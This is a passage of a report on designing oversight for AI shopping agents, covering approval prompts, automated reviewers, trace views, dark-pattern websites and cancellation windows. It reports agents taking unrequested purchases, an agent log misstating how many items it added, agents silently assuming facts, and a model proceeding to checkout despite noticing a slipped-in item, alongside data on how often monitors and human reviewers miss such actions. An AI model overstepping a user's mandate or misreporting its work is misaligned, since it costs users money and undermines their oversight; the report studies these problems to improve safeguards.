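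Users' past approvals also may not reliably reflect what they want. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Suppose a user has approved a more expensive brand of yoghurt four weeks in a row. If the agent adds it to the standing order, it may be learning a preference, or it may be making permanent a mistake the user never noticed. It would be safer for the agent to ask once whether the user wants to switch, showing the price of each brand.

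A similar problem can arise when developers train agents on user feedback. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that if developers treat approvals from tired users as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then examine the agent's actions even less. They argue that this feedback loop is possible but don't present evidence that it has happened.

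### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and small purchases. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

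One group approved or refused each action. In the second, an automated reviewer let eight of the required actions through and asked participants about the remaining ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
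|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Insurance approved, when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Lounge pass approved, when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Fewer prompts did not lead people to block more of the unrequested actions. With automated review, they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds when they were asked to approve every action, but they still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then they usually approved. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between this group and the group asked to approve every action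 was statistically reliable.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Yan counted an action as unrequested if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a traveller might want a lounge pass. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to confirm the flight, which also counted as unrequested. The study also involved no real money and took people only about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of prompts.

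People in all three groups felt equally in control, so asking users whether they felt in control would not have shown which design blocked the most charges. The users' own rules would have worked better if more of them had specified in advance whether to allow a charge. A rule like "never add insurance" blocks the $12 charge even if the user is distracted when the agent proposes it.

The share of prompts that should be refused may matter more than the total number of prompts. In Yan's study, people who were asked about every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, which made up more than a third of their prompts. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when there was only one per session, but the tasks were too different to settle the question. In Yan's study, automated review raised the share of prompts about unrequested actions from 39% to 70% but did not increase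 the number blocked. However, both shares are far higher than they would be for a purchasing agent that asks about every item.

### Changing how the prompt looks

The students in Vance and colleagues' experiment noticed the changing designs, and their attention declined more slowly. The effect was still visible after three weeks. But a new colour gives the user no new information about the purchase. Moving the price around the screen also makes it harder to compare this week's order with last week's, and a user who expects the screen to look different each time may be easier to fool with a fake one.

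For shopping, it makes more sense to vary the screen only when the purchase is different. A repeat grocery order could keep the same layout, with changed items at the top. A non-refundable hotel booking could use a layout the user never sees for groceries, with the cancellation terms where the product list would normally be. If a red screen and a warning symbol appeared for every substitute yoghurt, users would soon ignore them on the hotel booking too.

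### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add friction deliberately by making the user wait, click twice or answer a question before approving. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for interventions that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the decision.

Extra clicks alone don't seem to do much to prevent automatic approval. In the 2013 browser data, 84% of Firefox users who had made the first two clicks past a certificate warning also made the third. A forced pause has a similar weakness, because the user can look at something else until the button becomes active.

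In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested questions that made people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), people relied less on wrong suggestions when asked these questions than when given ordinary explanations, but they often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

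Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Shoppers who delegate to avoid thinking about groceries may respond similarly.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. The experiment compared four groups. One had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

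People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance, so neither type of question was reliably better than none. Combining them didn't help either. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a designer who chose between the two by asking users would have picked the one that led people to accept more flawed plans.

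For the hotel, a question about assumptions might be "The agent assumed that you can't change your dates. Is that right?" This is more useful than "Are you sure?", which a user can answer without knowing anything about the booking. The agent could also ask the user to type the arrival date before showing the date it found. Software can then compare the two dates, so catching a mismatch doesn't depend on how carefully the user reads.

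Software can already check the booking against the mandate, so the typed answer is useful mainly when the mandate itself is wrong, for example because the user picked the wrong weekend when writing it. Typing a date takes perhaps ten seconds, worth about $0.06 at $20 an hour, which is far less than $400. A ten-second question about each of thirty groceries would take five minutes, and the user would soon answer those automatically too.

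### One month of grocery orders

Batching combines many small decisions into one review, so the user sees fewer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present the changes together. An agent buying groceries, for example, could present the whole basket at once.

Suppose the agent places four 30-item orders a month, with the same error rates as before (1% for the 25 repeated items in each order and 10% for the five substitutes). On average, three items a month would be wrong, each costing $4.

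- **Approval per item.** Each prompt takes 8 seconds, as in Yan's study, and the user catches 13.6% of the mistakes, like Anthropic's testers.
- **Approval per basket.** One screen lists the substitutes and groups the repeated items on a single line. It takes 90 seconds to review, and the user catches half of the wrong substitutes but none of the wrong repeated items.
- **Exceptions only.** An automated reviewer compares every item with the mandate and last week's order. It flags three quarters of the wrong items, plus some good ones, for a total of eight items in three messages. Each message takes 20 seconds to open and understand, plus 10 seconds per item. The user catches half of the wrong items in these messages.

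| Per month | Per item | Per basket | Exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 120 | 4 | 3 |
| User's time | 16 min | 6 min | 2 min 20 s |
| Wrong items caught, out of 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Loss prevented | $1.63 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Cost of time | $5.33 | $2.00 | $0.78 |
| Net gain | −$3.70 | $2.00 | $3.72 |

The catch rates are guesses, and they favour the basket and the exceptions. But approving each item would do poorly even with an attentive user. Someone who caught half of all mistakes would prevent $6.00 of losses but spend $5.33 worth of time. The basket review is worth the time if the user catches at least a quarter of the wrong substitutes.

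Users may also pay more attention to a basket than to single items. Only one item in 40 is wrong, so a user who approves each one separately will almost always find that checking was unnecessary. But a basket has about a 54% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁵ × 0.90⁵). The user also has a week between baskets, which gives their attention time to recover.

With a basket, one tap approves all thirty items, even those the user skipped over. Users need to be able to reject a single item without rejecting the whole order. Otherwise, they may accept a bad substitute to avoid starting again.

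With these numbers, approval by exception beats the basket review only if the reviewer flags at least 46% of the wrong items. A reviewer that flags too many good items brings back the original problem. If it flagged 40 items a month in four messages, the user would spend eight minutes on them, more than they would spend reviewing the baskets.

### Does automated review only move the trust elsewhere?

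Automated review requires the user to trust a second system, which also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and it also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic writes that the reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

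Automated review may still be worth using because the human review it replaces can be worse. A careful person may outperform the automated reviewer, but Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Automated review can also check the thirtieth item in a basket as thoroughly as the first. It adds a check for people who would otherwise approve everything, but those who read each prompt carefully may be better off reviewing purchases themselves.

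Two checks are also less independent than they seem. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those that the reviewer blocked. The commands that were hard for the reviewer to catch also seem to have been hard for people, so adding an inattentive person would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

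A purchasing agent and its reviewer can share mistakes too. If a shop's page wrongly describes a room as refundable, both may treat it as refundable, especially if they use the same model. A reviewer that reads the agent's explanation may also accept its reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. A shopping reviewer could likewise compare the mandate directly with the seller's checkout data, though this wouldn't help if that data were wrong.

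More automation also gives users less practice and awareness, so they are less prepared for the decisions that still reach them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Someone who hasn't looked at a full grocery basket for six months may no longer know what coffee costs, and so can't judge whether a more expensive brand is reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies meant for workplaces, such as rotating reviewers and enforcing breaks. A household could instead review one full basket a month, which would take 90 seconds if the screen grouped the repeated items, or five minutes if the user checked each one.

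With automated review, the approval prompt for the hotel booking is useful only for catching mistakes the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 89% of wrong bookings, as it did with dangerous commands, the expected loss falls from $20 to $2.20. A one-minute prompt costing $0.33 is then worthwhile only if the user catches at least 15% of the remaining mistakes. A user who only repeats the reviewer's comparison of dates and prices may not catch that many.

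But the user has information the reviewer lacks. The user may have put the wrong weekend in the mandate, a friend may have offered a spare room since then, or the hotel may be the one where the user slept badly last year. Designers should use the prompt to ask about these things and leave the comparison of dates and prices to software. The user also has to decide which rules the reviewer applies and which purchases always need a person's approval. Non-refundable bookings are rare enough that requiring approval for each one adds little to approval fatigue.

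## Letting the user follow and review the agent's work

Most of what an agent does between approval prompts, such as setting a search filter or dropping a sold-out product, appears only in the trace, the record of the agent's steps that the interface shows to the user. Users can follow the trace while the agent works or read it later, and the designer decides how much of it they see.

### Four ways to keep watch

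| Form | What it demands of the user | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live viewing | Attention for the whole run | A wrong click or date, while there is still time to stop | Anything outside the page the agent has open |
| Progress summary | A glance now and then | A skipped stage or a stalled run | A wrong detail inside a stage marked as finished |
| Alert on exceptions | Nothing until it arrives, then an interruption | Broken limits, missing products, an agent that is stuck | Mistakes that neither the agent nor the checking software recognizes |
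| Review afterwards | A few minutes at a time the user chooses | Wrong products, totals and terms | Options the agent never opened |

Live viewing costs the most. If the agent takes ten minutes to fill the grocery basket, watching it costs the user $3.33 in time at $20 an hour. At the error rates assumed for the monthly orders, an unchecked basket loses $3.00 on average, so even a user who caught every mistake would be worse off. For the hotel, where the expected loss is $20, ten minutes of watching is worthwhile if the user catches at least one in six wrong bookings. But checking the dates and terms for one minute just before payment takes a tenth of the time.

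Reviewing the agent's work takes less time than following it as it happens, because the user sees a finished result and can skip the agent's detours. When the agent books a hotel, the review has to come after the search but before the payment.

### The controls in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines all four forms. Before the agent starts, it shows a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept ("co-planning"). While it works, text updates appear on one side of the screen and the agent's live browser on the other. The updates for each step collapse when the step is finished, and a progress bar shows how many steps remain.

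The user can pause the agent at any time, take over the browser and hand it back ("co-tasking"). The agent can also hand a step to the user, for instance when a site requires proof that the visitor is human, but it is instructed to try everything else first. A user running several tasks at once sees a red dot beside any that need an answer. At the end, the user can view the actions behind each step or ask follow-up questions ("answer verification").

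A separate "action guard" decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges each click. Because the model could misjudge a click, a purchasing agent with this design could still skip a checkpoint, as Operator did with the eggs.

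Alerts work badly when they depend on the agent recognizing that it is in trouble. Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent, running on the older model GPT-4o, on 162 general research questions with a simulated user, a second language model that had extra information about each question. Correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9% with the simulated user, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions. On another 18%, the agent gave no answer and the simulated user supplied one. Even if the final answers in both groups were all wrong, the agent still answered at least a fifth of all questions incorrectly without asking for help.

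An interface could also alert the user when a run takes much longer than usual, without relying on the agent's judgement. In a test on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs 237 seconds. A time-based alert would catch an agent that keeps trying and failing to add oat milk to the cart, but not one that quickly books the wrong weekend.

Twelve people tried the prototype in one-hour sessions. Several wanted to leave it running in the background, and one said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Some found the step summaries sufficient when they came back to a task, but one had trouble working out what the agent had done if he didn't check immediately. Six thought the agent didn't need their approval to add items to a basket, but participants did want to give approval before payment.

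### Small errors in long traces

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used the same sessions to examine how well people caught errors, then ran two more studies. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. The general public would probably find the traces harder to read.

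In the first study, people ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit plans, watch the browser and take over. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

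The participant whose pizza order was wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the log was wrong. The user had to compare the log with the basket, and software can do this more reliably by counting the items on the seller's page.

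The aquarium errors were even less visible. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct total. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because he happened to be watching at the right moment.

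Purchasing agents make many assumptions of this kind. An agent may assume that a hotel guest needs no parking, or that "milk" means the one-litre carton. Asking the user about each assumption would take too long, and the user may not read them if they are recorded in a long trace.

### When the steps look reasonable

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries:

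- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Text with citations:** a short justification of the answer, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that he might have done the same.

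A flowchart of the hotel search could read "search the city, filter by price, compare reviews, choose the best room". Every step is sensible, and the flowchart would look the same if the agent had entered the wrong dates. The user can judge the agent's method from the flowchart, but the expensive mistakes are usually in how the agent carried it out.

The comparison between the three designs is weak. Each was tested on different tasks, so easier tasks could explain the specification's lead, and the percentages correspond to just 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. People also took longest with the specification, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, partly because they struggled to connect the checklist with what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace most often with this design.

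### A faster view that found no more errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this view and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced the runs.

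The results are effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a small correction for small samples:

g ≈ (average with new view − average with old view) / standard deviation

People who found an error needed 271 seconds on average with the old view and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, or g = −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new view took less time. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign.

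| Measure | Old view | New view | g | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | A medium saving, 41 seconds |
| Time taken over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | A small saving, 12 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | Two more correct out of 48 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | Much surer of a wrong judgement |

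The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the old view and 11 of 24 with the new one. The two additional correct judgements with the new view came from people no longer rejecting right answers. So the redesign didn't help people find more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed.

All of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on errors extends slightly past zero, and the one for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it barely excludes zero. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which they would be unlikely to do for a weekly grocery order, and this may have reduced the difference between the two views.

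Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A fully automatic version might make other mistakes. In a purchasing system, a requirement should get a tick only if software has compared it with the seller's checkout data.

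The 41 seconds saved are worth only $0.23 at $20 an hour. The overconfidence could cost far more on a hotel booking if it led a user who was unsure about the dates to pay without opening the calendar. However, people caught 13 of the 24 errors with either view, close to the one half assumed in the earlier examples. They took about four minutes per answer, though, and knew that errors were likely.

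### Websites that mislead the agent

Shops can also steer an agent into a mistake with "dark patterns", which are interfaces that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video streaming, each with one dark pattern, and compared how agents, people, and people supervising an agent responded.

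The study tested six agents. Four were general language models connected to a browser, and two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built to operate a computer. Among the general models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided 10 of the 16 patterns. They rarely identified the manipulation, and often avoided it only because they took the first reasonable option. Noticing the manipulation didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw that a site had added a duplicate item to the basket but went to the checkout anyway.

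Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns by itself and stopping to ask the user at the other five. Tang and colleagues therefore used recordings of Operator for the second phase. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play on, or skip the task if they disagreed. The participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

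| Pattern | Operator alone | People alone, avoided | People supervising, avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Option that leads somewhere unexpected | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Harmful default setting | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | Asked the user | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
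| Unnecessary registration | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Average of all 16 patterns | 11 avoided, 5 asked | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the influence of the patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in their figures, avoidance rates rose in only ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so one person shifts it by roughly nine percentage points.

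Much of the gain also came from Operator. The supervised avoidance rate averaged 98% over the 11 patterns that Operator avoided by itself, where the user had little to do except let the recording continue. The five patterns where Operator asked are a better test of the user's contribution. Supervisors avoided 54% of these on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Some did so without recognizing the manipulation, by skipping the task when the agent's behaviour seemed odd, which protected them but left the shopping undone.

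Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the agents' 2025 scores may not apply to current products. The observations about supervisors depend less on which models were tested.

### Why watching narrowed attention

People supervising the agent looked mainly at whatever it was working on. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the product it selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One said he "did not even see other ones". 66% of supervisors said they had noticed nothing manipulative, compared with 59% of people working alone.

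Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling and attribute part of it to the split screen, which shows the agent's text on one side and its browser on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the display changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Because they put effort into understanding the agent, they had less left for examining the page.

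The experiment probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. A recording shows only the parts of a page that the agent scrolled to, and Operator bypassed many of the traps, so supervisors had fewer chances to notice them. The difference between 66% and 59% is also small. But an ordinary live view also shows only what the agent scrolls to, unless the user takes over the browser.

Someone watching the search for the $400 hotel room would see the agent open one suitable prepaid room after another, but would never see the 14 rooms that its filter had removed. Like the approval screen, a live view would therefore need to mention them. The reason for each choice could appear next to the product, so the user doesn't have to look away from the page.

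### What experienced users do

These studies lasted about an hour each, and people may supervise differently after months of practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides usage data on its programming agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

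Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* focuses more on how rarely anyone intervenes, since even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

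Several other things could explain these numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they prefer. Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users averaged about five sessions a day and may have worked differently from the start.

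Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Since results can improve while interventions fall, a higher intervention rate isn't evidence of better supervision.

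The data therefore show a different style of supervision, but not whether it works better. Judging that would require knowing how many serious errors each group let through. Anthropic's later study with planted commands measured a detection rate of 13.6%, but for approval prompts, not interruptions. Later usage will also be hard to compare with these figures, because Anthropic has since made automated review the default on several plans.

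Shoppers will have trouble developing the same habits. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later usage report from Anthropic. A household that orders groceries once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions. Programmers can also run the agent's code to see whether it works, while a shopper may not discover that an item is the wrong size until it arrives.

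Interrupting an agent helps only if the user does it before the damage is done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken through its API were irreversible. Paying for a non-refundable room is one such action, and it happens too quickly for the user to interrupt.

### A review page for the groceries

A single review is appropriate for the sums involved in the weekly order, and it happens after the agent has filled the basket but before it pays. The review page below starts with the places where the agent departed from the mandate.

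| Order on the page | What the user sees | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside your limits | Substitute oat milk: $3.42 a litre, 22% more than last week's $2.80. Your limit is 15%. | Keep, replace, remove |
| 2. Unconfirmed | New muesli: the shop provides no ingredient list, so it may contain nuts. | Replace, remove |
| 3. Left out | Gluten-free bread: sold out, and you allowed no substitute. | Choose another, leave out |
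| 4. Assumption | Delivery on Friday from 18:00 to 20:00, because your usual time was full. | Keep, change |
| 5. Changed within your limits | Three other substitutes, $0.90 dearer in total. | Open the list |
| 6. Repeated | 24 products with the same name, size and quantity as last week. | Open the list |
| Total | 29 products for $86.12. Last week: 30 products for $89.40. | Place the order |

The user can deal with the first four rows without reading about the 24 repeated products. This suits the many participants in the first Microsoft study who examined the trace only if something in the result looked wrong. Four participants also wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal, so the page offers "replace" as well as "keep" and "remove". If the user doesn't respond by the Thursday deadline, the agent can leave out the oat milk and the muesli and order the rest, because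 the mandate allows up to five missing items.

Ordinary software should take the prices, quantities and product count from the shop's basket. If the agent's log lists 30 products and the basket holds 29, the software would show the discrepancy at the top of the page, where the participant with the pizza order would have seen it. Clicking on a row would open the part of the trace behind it, such as the screenshot with the oat milk's price. Next to it, the page could show two other brands the shop has in stock, since a user who sees only the agent's choice is unlikely to think about the alternatives.

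The repeated products have no green ticks, because the software has compared only their names, sizes and quantities. It can't detect that the household still has three jars of last week's pasta sauce. Under the earlier assumptions, with an error rate of 1% for repeated products and software that flags three quarters of the errors, about 6% of orders would still have a wrong product in the closed list. The list's heading should therefore describe what the software compared and avoid a phrase like "24 products checked".

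## Stopping, changing and undoing a purchase

A user who spots a mistake in the trace or on the review page needs an override to correct it. Which overrides can still help depends on how far the purchase has got:

| Override | Who has to cooperate | How long it is available | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The agent's software | Until the agent sends the payment | Seconds, plus the risk that the price changes |
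| Take over the browser | The agent's software | Until payment | The rest of the shopping, by hand |
| Edit the basket | The shop's website | Until the order is placed, or until the shop's cut-off for changes | Seconds per item |
| Cancel a held order | The shop or marketplace | 24 hours for Amazon's automatic purchases | About a minute, if the user reads the notice |
| Return the goods | The seller and a carrier | 14 days after delivery under EU law; elsewhere, often whatever the shop allows | Packing, often postage, and a wait for the refund |
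| Dispute the charge | The card issuer, then the seller's bank and the seller | For billing errors on US credit cards, 60 days after the first statement showing the charge | Letters and evidence, with no guarantee |
| Revoke the agent's access | The agent's provider and every company holding a payment permission | At any time, but only for future purchases | Setting everything up again later |

Before payment, a user who wants to stop or change a purchase depends only on software, as the shoppers in the eye-tracking experiment did. After payment, other people have acted on the agent's choice. For example, the hotel has stopped offering the room, or a warehouse worker has packed the parcel. To change or undo the purchase, the user then needs the seller's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

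### Stopping the agent before it pays

Suppose the user presses pause just after the agent has sent the hotel payment. The agent stops, but the payment goes through because the hotel and the bank are already processing it. If the screen shows only "Stopped", the user may think they haven't been charged, and may even book another room and pay twice. The message should therefore show what happened to the purchase, such as "Stopped before payment" or "Stopped, but the hotel has already charged $400". If the payment status is still unclear, the software should show that and check with the hotel before the user or agent tries again.

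A pause also depends on the agent's software carrying it out, but cancelling the virtual card or payment token does not. A stop button can both pause the agent and cancel the card or token.

When a user takes over the browser, the agent's settings stay in place, so the filter that hid 14 hotel rooms from the agent hides them from the user too. At that point, the interface should list the filters, coupons and delivery options the agent has set. The agent needs a similar list of the user's changes when it gets control back. If the user has removed the muesli, an agent that only compares the basket with last week's list will add it again.

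Corrections to a standing order also have to last. If someone removes an expensive yoghurt from this week's basket, it will be back next week unless the agent also changes the mandate. The "remove" button could offer "this week" and "always", which adds one tap but saves the user from making the same correction every week.

### Buying first and letting the user cancel

An agent doesn't have to wait for approval if the user can cancel afterwards at no cost. With delayed execution, the agent places the order, the user receives a notice, and the order becomes final only after a set period. A user who is happy with the purchase doesn't need to do anything.

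To set up an automatic purchase on Amazon, a shopper opens a product page, asks the assistant to buy the item when its price falls to a target, such as $25 for a set of dumbbells, and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy" to confirm, as Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes. The assistant checks the price every 30 minutes. When the price reaches the target, Amazon charges the shopper's default card and uses their default address. The shopper gets a notice and has 24 hours to cancel, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*.

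Modern Retail found fine print in the assistant that gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships". This suggests that Amazon waits a day before shipping, so a shopper who cancels has nothing to return. Techlicious reports the same 24 hours, citing Amazon's FAQ on automatic buying. But Amazon's May 2026 announcement of Alexa for Shopping lists the feature without mentioning the window, so shoppers who learned about it there might not know that they can cancel.

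The window is long by Amazon's standards. Buyers in the United Kingdom can normally cancel an order themselves for only 30 minutes, after which they have to ask the seller, according to Amazon's seller help page *Order cancellations*. Sellers can extend this period to at most 72 hours, according to Amazon's *Order Management*, and buyers can no longer cancel once the seller confirms shipment. With a longer window, sellers either ship later or pack some orders that buyers then cancel.

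Automatic buying is also an easy case for a cancellation window, because the shopper has already chosen the product and the price, and the agent decides only when to buy. The agent should rarely buy the wrong product, so the window mainly helps shoppers whose circumstances have changed. A request stays active for up to six months, and in that time the shopper may have bought the product elsewhere or moved house.

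For less certain choices, Amazon leaves the decision with the shopper. Its Scheduled Actions can add pet food or children's snacks to the cart every month, and the shopper reviews the cart and checks out. The "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases from other retailers itself, using the shopper's primary card and address. Amazon's announcement does not include a cancellation window for these purchases, and offering one would be harder because another company ships the goods.

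An agent can also create a delay without anyone else's cooperation, for example by filling the basket on Wednesday, notifying the user, and ordering on Thursday unless they object. However, a product may sell out in the meantime. A payment company can instead use "delayed capture", where the bank reserves the amount when the customer orders and the seller collects it later. Electronic Payments International reports that ING used this method together with biometrics in an agent payment involving Worldline and Visa. Releasing a reserved amount is simpler than refunding a payment, but the user still needs the seller to accept the cancellation.

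### What happens if nobody reads the message

An agent that asks for approval doesn't buy if the user doesn't answer, but a purchase with a cancellation notice becomes final even if the user never reads the notice. The choice between the two therefore depends on which outcome is worse.

Let s be the chance that the user responds in time, and suppose for now that it is the same for both messages. Let A be the average cost when they do respond, including their time and the mistakes they miss. E is the expected loss from a purchase nobody checks, and M is the cost of not buying. If cancelling is free and always works, then

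expected cost of a prompt = s × A + (1 − s) × M

expected cost of a cancellation window = s × A + (1 − s) × E

The prompt costs more by (1 − s) × (M − E), so the window is better whenever M is larger than E.

Reviewing the grocery basket takes 90 seconds ($0.50) and leaves $2.00 of undetected mistakes under the earlier assumptions, so A is $2.50. The user loses an average of $3.00 on an unchecked basket. If the order is never placed, the user has to shop by hand for 25 minutes, so M is $8.33.

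For the hotel, A is $10.33 with a one-minute check that catches half of the wrong bookings, and the expected loss on an unchecked booking is $20. If the room is gone in a quarter of the cases where the user doesn't answer, and the next suitable room costs $40 more, M is $10.

| Chance that the user responds in time | Groceries: prompt | Groceries: window | Hotel: prompt | Hotel: window, if cancelling were free | Hotel: notice after a non-refundable booking |
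|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.08 | $2.55 | $10.30 | $11.30 | $20.30 |
| 50% | $5.42 | $2.75 | $10.17 | $15.17 | $20.17 |
| 10% | $7.75 | $2.95 | $10.03 | $19.03 | $20.03 |

The window is better for the groceries at every response rate. The grocery review page described earlier already works partly this way, since it orders most of the basket at the deadline if the user doesn't respond. For the hotel, the prompt is better even if the hotel allows free cancellation, because an unchecked booking loses more on average than a missed one. If the room were so likely to sell out that more than half of the unanswered prompts led to losing it, M would exceed $20 and the window would be better. With a non-refundable room, the notice only informs users of a loss they can't reverse.

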